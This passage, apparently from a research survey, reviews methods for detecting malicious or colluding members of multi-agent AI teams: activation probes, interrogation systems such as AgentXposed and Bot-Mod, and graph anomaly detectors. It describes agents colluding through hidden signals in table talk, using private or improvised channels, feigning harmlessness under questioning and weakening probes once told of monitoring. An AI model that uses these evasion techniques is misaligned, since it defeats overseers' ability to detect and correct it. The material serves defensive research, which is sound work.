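For Qwen3-235B, moving from one agent to a centralized team (which *ORBIT* calls a "star") raised the rate by 19 points, with an interval from 7 to 31. The other two models showed no clear change. One explanation is that a worker told only to click a certain button has less reason to refuse than an agent planning the whole email. But missing context can't fully explain the increase, because adding a shared memory barely changed the rate.

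The choice of model mattered more here than whether the model worked alone or in a team. Alone, Llama 70B completed 27% of the harmful tasks and Sonnet 4.6 completed none.

Monitoring also more than offset the team's disadvantage. The Qwen team's rate fell from 36% to 10% with the stateless monitor and to 9% with the guardian, both below the unmonitored single agent's 17%. Different models scored the undefended and defended runs, so the drop is slightly uncertain. There is no comparison between a monitored single agent and a monitored team, so we can't tell whether the same monitor works less well on a team.

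Earlier work by Hagag and colleagues (2026), which *ORBIT* reproduces, tested GPT-4o on desktop tasks under different architectures. The agent completed 2 of 44 harmful tasks alone, 4 in a centralized team, 6 in a team of peers and 7 in a chain. Every team completed more harmful tasks than the single agent, but the numbers are too small to rank the teams with confidence. In the browser tasks, the centralized team was the worst arrangement for Qwen3-235B, so companies have no safe structure they can simply copy.

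Agents given the means to collude do not always cause harm. In another task, four agents playing software developers divided up work, and three of them had a private channel and orders to maximise their own rewards. These coalitions did not reliably earn more than the honest member under any communication structure. In centralized teams, they earned about 6 points less per member when running on two small models, and nearly 13 points less with GPT-5.4. Unlike Anthropic's price-fixing agents, they found no scheme that raised their earnings. The monitors had nothing to prevent, so these runs don't measure how well the monitors work.

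### Reading the whole conversation

Teams are also arguably easier to monitor. A single model can plan a harmful act internally without writing any of it down. Team members have to coordinate, and if they do so in messages, they leave evidence that a lone model would not. Examples include the notes in *ORBIT*'s shared files and the tens of thousands of messages from the attack on Hugging Face.

A monitor has to read all the members' messages together to use this evidence. At each turn, it receives the conversation so far and estimates how likely each member is to be malicious. If it runs before each tool call, it can block the second half of a two-part flaw, because the first half is already in the record. It usually cannot block the first half, which may look like ordinary work until the second arrives. The amount of text to read also grows with the team. If five members each write 100 messages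 of 500 tokens, five guardians that each reread one member's messages after every new one read about 12.6 million tokens in total. A monitor that rereads the joint conversation after every message reads about 62.6 million.

Checking once per round would reduce this a great deal, and the monitor can be a small model. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) describes an overseer for a chess-playing team of four. The overseer uses a language model with about 3 billion parameters and runs on a local graphics card. Every turn, it separately estimates the probability that each member is the imposter, based on all four members' opening messages and that member's follow-up. It shows the honest members its estimates for their teammates before they vote. It doesn't block anything, so the team keeps control, but the warning is useful only if the members act on it.

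*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tests how much a public conversation reveals. Groups of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, held four rounds of discussion and then voted. In 1,000 of the runs, one or more members had secret instructions to push the group towards the worse option, and if there were several, they also had a private channel. Two language models read the public discussion and judged whether each member was secretly coordinating. Both reached an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote, but 0.67 before it, when a warning would still have been useful.

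Reading the conversations more carefully would not have helped much, because in 57% of the attempts no colluder argued publicly for the worse option before the vote. To estimate how well any monitor could do from members' stated positions, the researchers labelled each member's position in each round and trained a classifier on the labels. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless runs, it caught 5% of the attempts. In a second task, where a board of agents decides whether to accept a flawed code change, it caught 36%. Most of the silent attempts failed, since members who never argue for an option rarely persuade the others. Only 19% of the successful attempts were silent.

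These results weaken the argument from readable messages but don't refute it, because the monitor could not read the private channel. A company that runs its own team can record every channel it provides. In the same experiments, a classifier based on word counts caught 20% of attempts from the public messages and 49% from the members' instructions and private messages. Part of the gain came from reading the instruction to collude, which the company would not have if the malicious member got its goal during training. The company also cannot record a channel it doesn't know about, such as the message board that agents improvised at OpenAI.

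Members may also hide their coordination in ordinary-looking text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) had two members of a four-member group cheat at blackjack by passing secret information through their table talk. Language models that read the conversation could not tell these games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of the signalling. Even with some examples, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 such games.

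### Probes inside the members

Rose and colleagues therefore looked inside the members. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internals, which researchers call activations. To train one, the researchers recorded activations from colluding and honest agents and fitted a logistic regression, which finds the direction *d* that best separates the two groups. For a new agent *j* with activations *z*<sub>*j*</sub>, the suspicion score is

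*s*<sub>*j*</sub> = *z*<sub>*j*</sub> · *d*.

The monitor then has to turn the members' scores into one verdict on the team. It can take the highest score, or compare the most suspicious members with the rest. For a group of four with exactly two colluders, Rose and colleagues use the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest. A real operator would not know how many members collude. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* deals with this by trying groups *C* of every size and choosing the one with the largest value of

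*S*(*C*) = (average score in *C* − average score outside *C*) / √(1/|*C*| + 1/(*n* − |*C*|)),

where |*C*| is the number of members in the group and *n* the number in the team. The denominator corrects for the fact that averages over few members vary more by chance.

Suppose the first coder scores 2.8, the reviewer 2.6, the tester 0.3, the planner 0.2 and the second coder 0.1. Suspecting only the first coder gives *S* = 1.79. Suspecting the first coder and the reviewer gives 2.74, and adding the tester lowers it to 1.92. The monitor would therefore flag the first coder and the reviewer.

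No rule for combining the scores is known to be best in every case. Rose and colleagues note that the best rule depends on how many members collude and how strongly each one's activations indicate collusion, and in their tests it varied between models and tasks. In the discussion experiments of *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, using the highest single score detected collusion at least as well as pooling all the scores, and pooling was useful mainly for identifying the suspected members.

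A monitor that reads model internals needs access to those of every member, and most companies that rent their models cannot get it. Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, so a team that mixes models to avoid shared blind spots would need several probes, with scores on a common scale.

With that access, probes trained on committee discussions separated colluding from honest groups on four openly available models, with an AUROC of 1.00 on similar discussions and 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack games. They did less well on six new kinds of task, which included sabotaged code reviews. On these tasks, the best method caught only 38% of collusion on Llama-3.1-70B, using one check at the end of a run and with false alarms limited to 1%. Rose and colleagues also describe how to add up evidence over repeated checks without exceeding a chosen false-alarm rate, but have yet to test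 it at scale.

### Detecting the instruction or the decision

In those tests, every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* checks this by adding agents that receive the same instruction and refuse it. Rose and colleagues' method could not tell these refusers from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46.

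*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) proposes a different detector, which checks the active members at every step of the team's work and flags those whose activations differ from normal. The detector's code was not public, so the researchers rebuilt it from the paper. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 19% of agents given no special instruction.

They also trained new probes. They trained one on refusers and other harmless agents that resemble colluders, and another on agents that all had the same instructions and were free to join the scheme or refuse, plus some further harmless examples. The table compares the probes before the vote, with false alarms in at most 1% of harmless runs.

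| Monitor | Attempts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Language models reading the public discussion | 10% and 25% | 0.67 |
| Rose and colleagues' method | 6% | 0.78 |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86% | 0.99 |
| Probe trained on free choices | 45% | 0.91 |

The 86% is misleading because the refusers' instructions included a sentence stating that they had declined, which the probe could detect. When the researchers removed the secret instructions and private messages from the text the model was processing, the probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe also flagged 59% of the runs in which the colluders never acted on their instructions. The probe trained on free choices still had an AUROC of 0.73 after the same removal, so the activations seem to contain some information about the agent's decision. However, this probe missed more than half of the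 attempts.

An alarm triggered by instructions can still be useful if the operator can't see those instructions, for example when a coding agent has read a malicious web page. But an agent that reads such a page and ignores it may set off the same alarm. The operator would then know that someone had attacked the agent, but not whether the attack had worked.

Some malicious members have no instruction to detect. To imitate them, the researchers trained the goal of colluding directly into some agents' weights. The probe trained with refusers distinguished these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995, even though no text in their context mentioned collusion. At its old threshold, however, it raised false alarms in 21 to 28% of the harmless runs. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding runs. The colluding agents had also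 learned from other colluders' replies, so the probes may have detected traces of that training rather than the goal of colluding.

Agents can make the probes less reliable without any special training. When the researchers told all the agents that a monitor was reading their activations, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to avoid detection. Most of the loss came from a general drop in scores, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it. The experiments did not include agents trained to defeat the probes, which would be a harder test.

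Collusion that nobody ordered is even harder to detect. Rose and colleagues tried their probes on pairs of agents that approved each other's work although a software bug kept them from checking it properly. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. The agents' written justifications and reflections mentioned colluding in only 2 of 229 such cases, and some of the cases may have been poor judgement rather than collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* found text much more revealing in published episodes from the study on which this set-up was based. Its probe scored 0.50, while a classifier that only counted words scored 0.89, because the agents in those episodes discussed the collusion openly. Messages may therefore be far more useful to a monitor in one version of a task than in another.

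## Questioning members to uncover hidden intent

A monitor can question a team's members as well as observe what they write, do and compute. Suppose it asks the coder who proposed the seven-day reset link how it arrived at seven days and what it looked at first. An honest coder can answer from its working record. It may have copied the figure from the code for newsletter links, or the planner may have suggested it. A malicious coder chose the figure to serve a hidden goal, so it has to invent another reason. An infected coder might name the teammate that misled it and so lead the monitor to the source.

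Questioning might also get around Hu and Wang's limit, under which no monitor can tell honest from malicious work if both produce the same messages equally often. The limit applies to the messages a monitor reads, and questioning adds a new message, the answer. A malicious member's hidden instructions are still in its context when it answers, so they may show in the answer even if they did not show in the work. The member can lie, but researchers have built two systems intended to get more information from an answer than whether the member admits something.

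### Personality profiles and follow-up questions

The older system is AgentXposed, which Xie and colleagues built to detect their four covert behaviours. A language model judge reads a member's early messages and scores six personality traits from 1 to 10: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The traits come from HEXACO, a psychological model of personality. Xie and colleagues chose it because psychologists have linked the honesty-humility trait to deceptive and exploitative behaviour in people.

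The judge updates the scores as the team works. If *s*<sub>*i*,0</sub><sup>(*k*)</sup> is member *i*'s starting score on trait *k*, and *s*<sub>*i,t*</sub><sup>(*k*)</sup> is its score after turn *t*, the deviation is

Δ<sub>*i,t*</sub><sup>(*k*)</sup> = |*s*<sub>*i,t*</sub><sup>(*k*)</sup> − *s*<sub>*i*,0</sub><sup>(*k*)</sup>|.

AgentXposed averages this over the six traits and starts asking questions when the average exceeds a threshold τ, which the researchers set to 1.

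Suppose the judge first gives the coder 7 on every trait. After the coder defends its seven-day link against two objections, the judge lowers honesty-humility to 3, agreeableness to 5 and conscientiousness to 6. The average deviation is (4 + 2 + 1)/6 = 1.17, which is enough to start the questioning. A change in honesty-humility alone would not be enough, because even a drop from 7 to the lowest possible score gives 6/6 = 1, which doesn't exceed the threshold. The formula also ignores the direction of a change, so a coder that became more patient and better organised would move towards the threshold too.

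A language model then writes questions for each member, based on the conversation so far and the member's latest answer. Its instructions, which draw on the Reid technique, a police interrogation method, are to challenge inconsistencies, present evidence of possible deception, and play down the seriousness of deceiving to make admitting it easier. The judge rescores the member after each answer, and AgentXposed decides whom to name based on the size of the deviation.

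In the published example, a team of peers had to identify a battle in a history question. The accepted answer was the Battle of Badr, but one member argued for the Battle of Uhud and cited only historians who supported that answer. The judge lowered the member's scores for honesty-humility, agreeableness and conscientiousness. When AgentXposed challenged the member to explain why it disagreed with the consensus, it replied in a conciliatory tone but did not address the evidence against its answer.

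### How often AgentXposed finds the right member

Xie and colleagues tested AgentXposed on conversations about MMLU questions. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Malicious member's behaviour | Layered | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for a worse option | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Shifts the question | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| States false facts | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Delays | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

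F1 was much higher for undisguised members. In centralized teams, it was above 0.89 both for members that confidently stated fabricated facts and for members instructed to be manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic.

In decentralized teams, AgentXposed found only 56% of the delaying members, although 76% of its flags were right. These percentages are consistent with finding 45 of 80 malicious members and wrongly flagging 14 innocent ones. The other entries also fit tests with 80 malicious members and 12 to 16 wrong flags. With 80 cases, recall (the share of malicious members found) has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the layered team's higher recall could be chance. Xie and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for it, though: odd behaviour stands out more when each member has a narrow role. They do not give the number of honest members tested, which is needed to calculate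 a false-positive rate.

Xie and colleagues also tried two other personality models. F1 was 2 to 12 points lower with the Myers-Briggs types than with HEXACO, and 6 to 15 points lower with the Big Five, the five traits most psychologists use. They take this as evidence for HEXACO, but the judge's instructions differed too. The HEXACO version listed warning signs such as needless complication, irrelevant factors, opinions stated as facts and attempts to steer the team to worse solutions, which come close to describing the four covert behaviours. The Big Five version had no such list, and the list may have helped more than the choice of personality model.

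### Whether personality scores reveal malice

Psychologists use traits because they predict, to some extent, how a person will act, but it isn't clear that they do so for language models. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then tasks that measured things like risk-taking and giving in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in people, and chance would give 50%. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its self-reported agreeableness but hardly changed how often it gave in.

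Broad personality traits predict specific actions only weakly, even in people, so Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) also asked models what they intended to do in the task itself. Their paper, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy. Within a single conversation, the models' answers about the specific behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40 with what they then did, about the same as in people. The best Big Five traits reached 0.06 to 0.07, which was indistinguishable from zero. A monitor would therefore do better to ask the tester which checks it plans to run than to estimate how conscientious it is.

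The improvement has limits. For sycophancy, the correlation fell sharply when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was negative even within one conversation, at −0.53. None of these models had a hidden goal, so the results show only how well models predict their own behavior when they have no reason to lie.

AgentXposed avoids part of this problem because its judge infers the traits from a member's behaviour rather than from its self-description. But the judge is instructed to lower the honesty score when a member behaves deceptively, so a falling score records the judge's suspicion of deception and isn't separate evidence for it. Averaging this score with one for extraversion probably makes it less useful.

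Measuring deviation can miss a member that was malicious from its first message, because its behavior may never change. If the judge bases the starting profile on early messages, a consistently deceptive coder begins with a low honesty score and keeps it. In the published example, AgentXposed avoided this by giving the member a neutral starting profile and also comparing it with the team's average. With a neutral start, however, the deviation measures how suspicious the messages look to the judge rather than a change in the member. Comparison with the team can also cast suspicion on a lone honest objector, who differs from the team too. AgentXposed's instructions for the questioner include exploring patterns of disagreement with the consensus, so a tester who alone knew that old reset links still worked could easily become the main suspect.

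### Honest members change too

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much models change during real programming work. They stopped a coding session of 9,643 steps at various points and asked questions such as which programming language the model liked best. Models tend to say they have no preferences when asked in a fresh conversation, but they were more likely to name a favourite in the middle of the session. A judge scored how closely each reply kept to the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3. Although none of the 23 models had been given a malicious goal, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower during the session than after meaningless text of the same length, and the change often appeared early.

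Outside judges' ratings of a model can also change while the model's self-ratings stay nearly the same. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms in neutral 18-turn conversations. For the strongest symptoms, the models' self-ratings rose by 0.2 points on a 36-point scale between turns 6 and 18, while the judges' ratings fell by 3.5. The judges also agreed less with one another as the conversations went on. Models with no assigned personality barely changed, so this finding matters more for team members with strongly characterised roles than for those with ordinary roles, such as a tester.

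Drift may be a small problem in coding teams. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured drift in models' internals and found that the models stayed within their normal range throughout conversations about coding and writing, but drifted far in conversations about users' emotional problems or the nature of AI. However, these conversations were with a simulated user and were far shorter than the sessions studied by Ding and colleagues. Discussion between agents may also be less stable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work by Baltaji and colleagues in which instructions to debate made agents' personas less stable. If so, the Challenger, the instruction that lets members dispute what they receive, could make a team more resistant to sabotage but also cause false alarms in a monitor that looks for drift.

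### The record of the Reid technique

The Reid technique is controversial even for questioning people. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) describes how investigators first interview a suspect to judge from words and body language whether the suspect is lying. Research does not support this stage. If they decide the suspect is lying, they assert guilt, reject denials, present evidence that may be false, and suggest excuses that make confessing easier. In 2017, a large American training firm stopped teaching the technique, partly because of the risk of false confessions.

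*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 experiments in which the researchers knew whether each accused volunteer was guilty. The odds of a false confession were 4.4 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 11) with accusatorial methods, such as the Reid technique, as with information-gathering methods. If 10% of innocent people confessed under information-gathering methods, about 33% would confess under accusatorial ones. The accusatorial methods did not produce more true confessions, and may have produced fewer.

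When questioned, a language model can confess to things it hasn't done. In tests reported by *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B answered questions about traits nobody had trained it to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself. For four of the traits, it confessed in 17.5 to 20% of cases. Two Qwen models did so in 0 to 2.5%, so the risk seems to depend heavily on the model.

AgentXposed's judge can react to evasive answers even without a confession, so the figures for false confessions can't be used as the system's error rate. They are still a reason to prefer questions that ask for information over questions that press for an admission.

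### Comparing explanations for an answer

*Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Bot-Mod, built for a social network of agents. To deal with lying, Bot-Mod works out which hidden goal would make an agent's answer most likely, rather than asking a judge whether the answer sounds honest.

Bot-Mod distinguishes five possible intents behind a post: genuine participation, covert promotion of a product, pushing a political or ideological agenda, getting others to reveal sensitive information, and spam. Only the first is harmless. A small language model, the moderator, reads the post and picks a label. Bot-Mod uses the moderator's probabilities for the five labels as a first estimate, or prior. These probabilities are far too confident, so Bot-Mod raises each to the power 1/7.86 and rescales them. A label that was 49 times as likely as another is then only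 about 1.6 times as likely.

Bot-Mod then asks the agent up to three questions. The first is about the agent's process, such as how it chose where to post, which it may not have prepared to explain. The second is a request for specifics that someone could check, such as links and threads. The third is a confident claim that the agent is serving some outside purpose, with an invitation to correct it. Bot-Mod picks at random from four versions of each question so that an agent cannot prepare for the exact wording.

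To score an answer, Bot-Mod gives the moderator a description of one of the five intents and has it compute the probability of each token in the answer, as if the moderator were writing the answer itself. Bot-Mod averages the logarithms of these probabilities, then repeats the process for the other four intents. If the answer is more probable for an agent that secretly promotes a product than for a genuine participant, it counts as evidence of promotion, even if the agent flatly denies promoting anything.

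Some descriptions make almost any answer more probable, so Bot-Mod subtracts the average score that answers to the same kind of question received under that intent in the training data. If ℓ̄<sub>*k*</sub>(*t*) is the average score per token of answer *k* under intent *t*, and μ<sub>*k*</sub>(*t*) is the usual score, the new probability of intent *t* is

*P*<sub>*k*</sub>(*t*) ∝ *P*<sub>*k*−1</sub>(*t*) × exp(β [ℓ̄<sub>*k*</sub>(*t*) − μ<sub>*k*</sub>(*t*)]).

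This is Bayes' rule with a weight β that controls how much one answer counts. The researchers fitted β = 15.4 on training data.

### A worked update

Suppose the intent is either malicious or harmless, and the post alone gives a 0.3 probability that it is malicious. The odds of malicious intent are then 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Each of the agent's three answers scores 0.1 per token higher under the malicious intent, so each answer multiplies the odds by exp(15.4 × 0.1), or 4.66.

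| | Odds of malicious intent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| After the first answer | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| After the second answer | 9.32 | 0.90 |
| After the third answer | 43.5 | 0.98 |

Bot-Mod stops when the probability of either malicious or harmless intent reaches 0.98, or after the third question. It then flags the agent if the probability of malicious intent is at least 0.5. In this example, that probability is 0.9775 before rounding, just under 0.98, so Bot-Mod stops because it has asked its third question, and it flags the agent because the probability is above 0.5.

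The weight matters because even a small lead of 0.1 per token adds up quickly. Over a 200-token answer, multiplying the unadjusted probabilities would make malice exp(20), or almost 500 million, times more likely. The weight counts the 200 tokens as only about 15 independent pieces of evidence, because tokens in the same answer are not independent of one another.

The three answers are not independent either. An agent that uses the same cover story three times gives three similar answers, but Bot-Mod's update counts each as new evidence. This may be one reason Bot-Mod is somewhat overconfident. When it reached a probability of at least 0.98, its verdict was right only 93% of the time.

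### Results on a social network for agents

Al-Lawati and colleagues tested Bot-Mod on synthetic posts and comments modelled on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. GPT-5 wrote the agents' instructions, including their hidden goals, and three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters played the agents. One of these models, Qwen3-8B, also served as the moderator. Their main measure, a composite F1, combines F1 for separating malicious from harmless agents (weight 0.7) with F1 for naming the right intent (weight 0.3). The table gives results first for communities that also appeared in the training data, then for new ones.

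| Monitor | Malicious agents flagged | Harmless agents flagged | Composite F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator reads only the post | 50%, 54% | 6%, 9% | 0.601, 0.600 |
| AgentXposed | 47%, 48% | 24%, 25% | 0.500, 0.492 |
| Judge reads Bot-Mod's questions and the answers | 64%, 70% | 14%, 15% | 0.655, 0.661 |
| Bot-Mod | 67%, 58% | 9%, 7% | 0.736, 0.684 |

AgentXposed did worse than a moderator that asked no questions. It caught slightly fewer malicious agents and wrongly flagged 21 to 28% of the harmless ones, depending on the type of post and community. This fits the objection that honest agents' profiles also shift, especially under accusatory questions. But the comparison put AgentXposed at a disadvantage. Xie and colleagues designed it for team conversations and evaluated it with the much larger GPT-4o, while here an 8-billion-parameter model wrote its questions and scored the answers.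 Bot-Mod's settings were also fitted to this kind of data.

Bot-Mod's low false-positive rate depended on which model served as moderator. It wrongly flagged 24 to 27% of harmless agents with Llama-3.1-8B and 35 to 40% with Mistral-7B, even after the researchers refitted its settings. The method assumes the moderator can predict how another model with a given goal would write, and some models are evidently worse at this.

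A second dataset contained simulated LinkedIn conversations in which attackers posed as recruiters, journalists or funding officers to extract confidential information. With nothing refitted, Bot-Mod reached an F1 of 0.867 for separating malicious from harmless agents, compared with 0.795 for AgentXposed and 0.771 for a moderator that only read the messages. AgentXposed-style questioning therefore helped a little here, perhaps because an agent seeking confidential information has a more definite purpose to hide.

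### What the questions contributed

Bot-Mod's prior alone had a composite F1 of 0.610 in the familiar communities, and questioning raised it to 0.736. Most of this gain depended on the choice of questions. When the researchers kept Bot-Mod's better scoring method but used AgentXposed's Reid-style questions, the F1 was 0.638, almost the same as with random questions (0.637).

The confident claim and the question about process accounted for most of the gain. Dropping either lowered the score by about 0.05, while dropping the request for specifics made no clear difference. The claim invites the agent to explain itself rather than pushing for a confession, though it may look like a Reid-style accusation. Asking for specifics may not have helped because Bot-Mod never checks them. It measures only how probable an answer is, so an invented link can score as well as a real one.

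Gains were larger for comments than for posts. Comments were less than half as long as posts and gave the moderator less information. Agents trying to extract information remained the hardest to identify, and in new communities their answers were slightly misleading.

### Agents told to act harmless

An agent may expect questions and prepare for them. To test this, Al-Lawati and colleagues let the malicious agents write their posts as before, then instructed them to behave harmlessly if a moderator questioned them.

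| Monitor | Malicious agents flagged before | After the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads Bot-Mod's questions and the answers | 64%, 70% | 53%, 57% |
| AgentXposed | 47%, 48% | 47%, 47% |
| Bot-Mod | 67%, 58% | 71%, 63% |

The ordinary judge tended to believe the agents, but Bot-Mod caught slightly more of them than before. The researchers say this is because an agent that suddenly protests its innocence writes less like a genuine participant, which makes its answer less probable under the harmless intent.

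This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The agents were small models, got one short instruction, and knew nothing about how Bot-Mod scored them. A stronger agent might answer as an honest participant would, and then the scores would not reveal its intent.

### Questioning a coding team

Bot-Mod's questions and verdicts are designed for a social network rather than a work team. Its list of intents doesn't include delaying a project or arguing for a worse design, and Al-Lawati and colleagues note that Bot-Mod assigns any goal missing from the list to the closest one on it. A company would have to write a new list for its coding team and collect answers from honest and malicious coders to refit the settings. It would still have trouble with honest mistakes, because a coder that wrongly but sincerely believes in seven-day links will answer like any other honest coder.

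The company can check a team member's answers, which is a great advantage over a social network. If the tester says which checks it ran, the tool log shows whether it ran them. The requests for specifics that contributed nothing on the social network might therefore be the most useful questions in a coding team.

Questions can also disturb the team's work. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. If a tester were asked whether it might be delaying the project, it could start skipping tests. A malicious member would learn from a question that it was under suspicion. Ding and colleagues' method suggests a way around both problems. They copied the conversation at a chosen point, questioned the copy and then discarded it, so the original session continued with no trace of the question. A company that runs its own team could question a copy of the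 coder this way. It could also ask each of several copies a different question, so that no answer influenced the next.

Unlike a probe, Bot-Mod doesn't need access to the members' internals. It needs token probabilities only from the moderator, which can be a small open model that the company runs itself. But examining each post took about 18 calls to the moderator. At that rate, examining 100 messages from each of five members would take about 9,000 calls, plus up to 1,500 answers from the members. Accepting a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.98 would cut the number of questions by more than a third without making the basic verdict less accurate. Even so, a company would probably want a less compute-intensive way to choose which members to question.

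## Detecting abnormal members from the communication graph

One way to choose suspects with less computation is to compare the members' messages with one another, taking into account who talks to whom. Most monitors of this kind use small neural networks instead of large language models, so they add little delay. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that three rounds of team discussion took 0.53 minutes on average without its detector and 0.56 minutes with it.

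### How a team becomes a graph

In these designs, the graph has a node for each member and a link from one member to another if the first sends messages to the second. A text encoder turns each message into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Several designs use Sentence-BERT, a small language model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

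A graph neural network then mixes each member's vector with those of its neighbours, the members that send it messages. After one round of mixing, a member's vector also reflects what its neighbours wrote, and after two rounds, what their neighbours wrote. Training determines how much each input to the mix counts, and a final step turns each member's vector into an anomaly score.

The table shows one round for the coding team, using two-number vectors. The planner exchanges messages with everyone, and the others communicate only with the planner. The first coder is malicious. Mixing here means taking the midpoint between a member's own vector and the average of its neighbours' vectors. The last two columns give each member's average cosine similarity to the other four.

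| Member | Own vector | Neighbours' average | After mixing | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | (5, 0) | (3.25, 2.75) | (4.13, 1.38) | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| First coder | (0, 5) | (5, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Second coder | (4, 3) | (5, 0) | (4.5, 1.5) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Tester | (4, 3) | (5, 0) | (4.5, 1.5) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Reviewer | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 0.65 | 0.89 |

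If the anomaly score is the negative of this similarity, the first coder is the most abnormal member both before and after mixing. But mixing shrank the gap between its score and the next highest from 0.35 to 0.04, because averaging makes the members' vectors more alike. Later designs therefore keep each member's own vector alongside the mixed one so that the network can compare them. The first coder's own vector is 7.1 away from its neighbours' average, while no other member's is more than 3.3 away.

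### Training on labelled attacks

The earliest of these designs is *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). After each round of discussion, it builds a graph in which each node has a vector representing a member's messages so far and each link has a vector representing what one member has told another. A graph neural network then estimates the probability that each member is malicious. The researchers trained the network on recordings of teams under attack, with each member labelled as an attacker or not.

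They used three kinds of attack, which most later papers reuse. In the first, some members have instructions to argue for wrong answers to questions from CSQA (common sense), MMLU or GSM8K. In the second, based on the InjecAgent dataset, the attack comes through a tool. In the third, based on PoisonRAG, a member has false information in its memory. The teams formed a chain, a tree, a star (the centralized structure) or a random graph.

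Attack success rate here means the share of members that behave wrongly, not the share of runs. With DeepSeek-V3 in a star topology, 25% of members gave wrong answers on CSQA before any discussion. After three rounds, 74% did so without a defence and 29% with G-Safeguard. G-Safeguard stopped most of the spread but could not prevent the initial compromise.

G-Safeguard did not always help. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it under all four structures. In the star, the rate rose from 17% to 25%. The detector was trained only on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, which might explain this, but it worked well for Haiku on most of the other attacks.

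Detection transferred better to larger teams. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on teams of eight and used it on teams of 20 to 80 without retraining. In a team of 65, it cut the share of members misbehaving after three rounds from 51% to 12%.

### Training without attacks

A company rarely has labelled records of attacks on its own team. BlindGuard needs only records of honest runs. It imitates malicious members by adding noise to some honest members' vectors:

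*x̃* = *x* + α ‖*x*‖ *u*,

where ‖*x*‖ is the length of the vector *x*, *u* is a random direction of length 1, and α sets the strength of the noise, normally 0.8. The second coder's vector (4, 3) has length 5, so the noise has length 4 and might turn it into (4, −1).

BlindGuard describes each member by its own vector, the average of its neighbours' vectors and the average of the whole team's vectors. A network learns to place honest members close together and artificially corrupted ones far from them. In a running team, the members least similar to the rest get the highest anomaly scores.

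Miao and colleagues compared BlindGuard with G-Safeguard and three general graph anomaly detectors, DOMINANT, PREM and TAM. The general detectors rarely exceeded an AUROC of 0.70 except on tool attacks. BlindGuard scored between 0.60 and 0.94. G-Safeguard, which was trained on labelled examples of each attack, scored between 0.94 and 1.00.

G-Safeguard fell behind BlindGuard when it faced a type of attack it hadn't trained on. After training on members with malicious instructions, it detected members with false memories with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 when it had trained on false memories. BlindGuard scored 0.73 to 0.79. A company that doesn't know how it will be attacked should therefore give much less weight to G-Safeguard's near-perfect scores.

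The graph's contribution is less clear. Miao and colleagues also computed anomaly scores directly from the Sentence-BERT vectors, with no training and no information about who talks to whom. On false memories, this method reached 0.71 to 0.75, against 0.73 to 0.76 for BlindGuard. On malicious instructions, BlindGuard did better by 7 to 20 points in three structures and slightly worse in the random one. Much of the signal on these tests therefore comes from what the members write.

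The standard test also gives the detector the number of malicious members, which is always three, usually out of eight. BlindGuard flags the three members with the highest scores, so in an honest team it would flag three innocent members. A version that flags members scoring above a fixed threshold avoids this. It protected about as well against malicious instructions, but let through considerably more false-memory attacks in two of the four communication structures.

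### Scoring single words

When a detector represents a whole message as one vector, a few suspicious words can be hidden in a long, ordinary text. The operator also can't tell from that vector why the detector flagged a member. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, which addresses both problems by also giving each token (a word or part of a word) its own vector.

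XG-Guard averages the members' vectors to get the theme of the current discussion, and measures how far each member is from it. It does this once with whole messages and once with single tokens. After putting both scores on a common scale, it combines them as

*s* = *s*<sub>message</sub> + *c* × *s*<sub>token</sub>,

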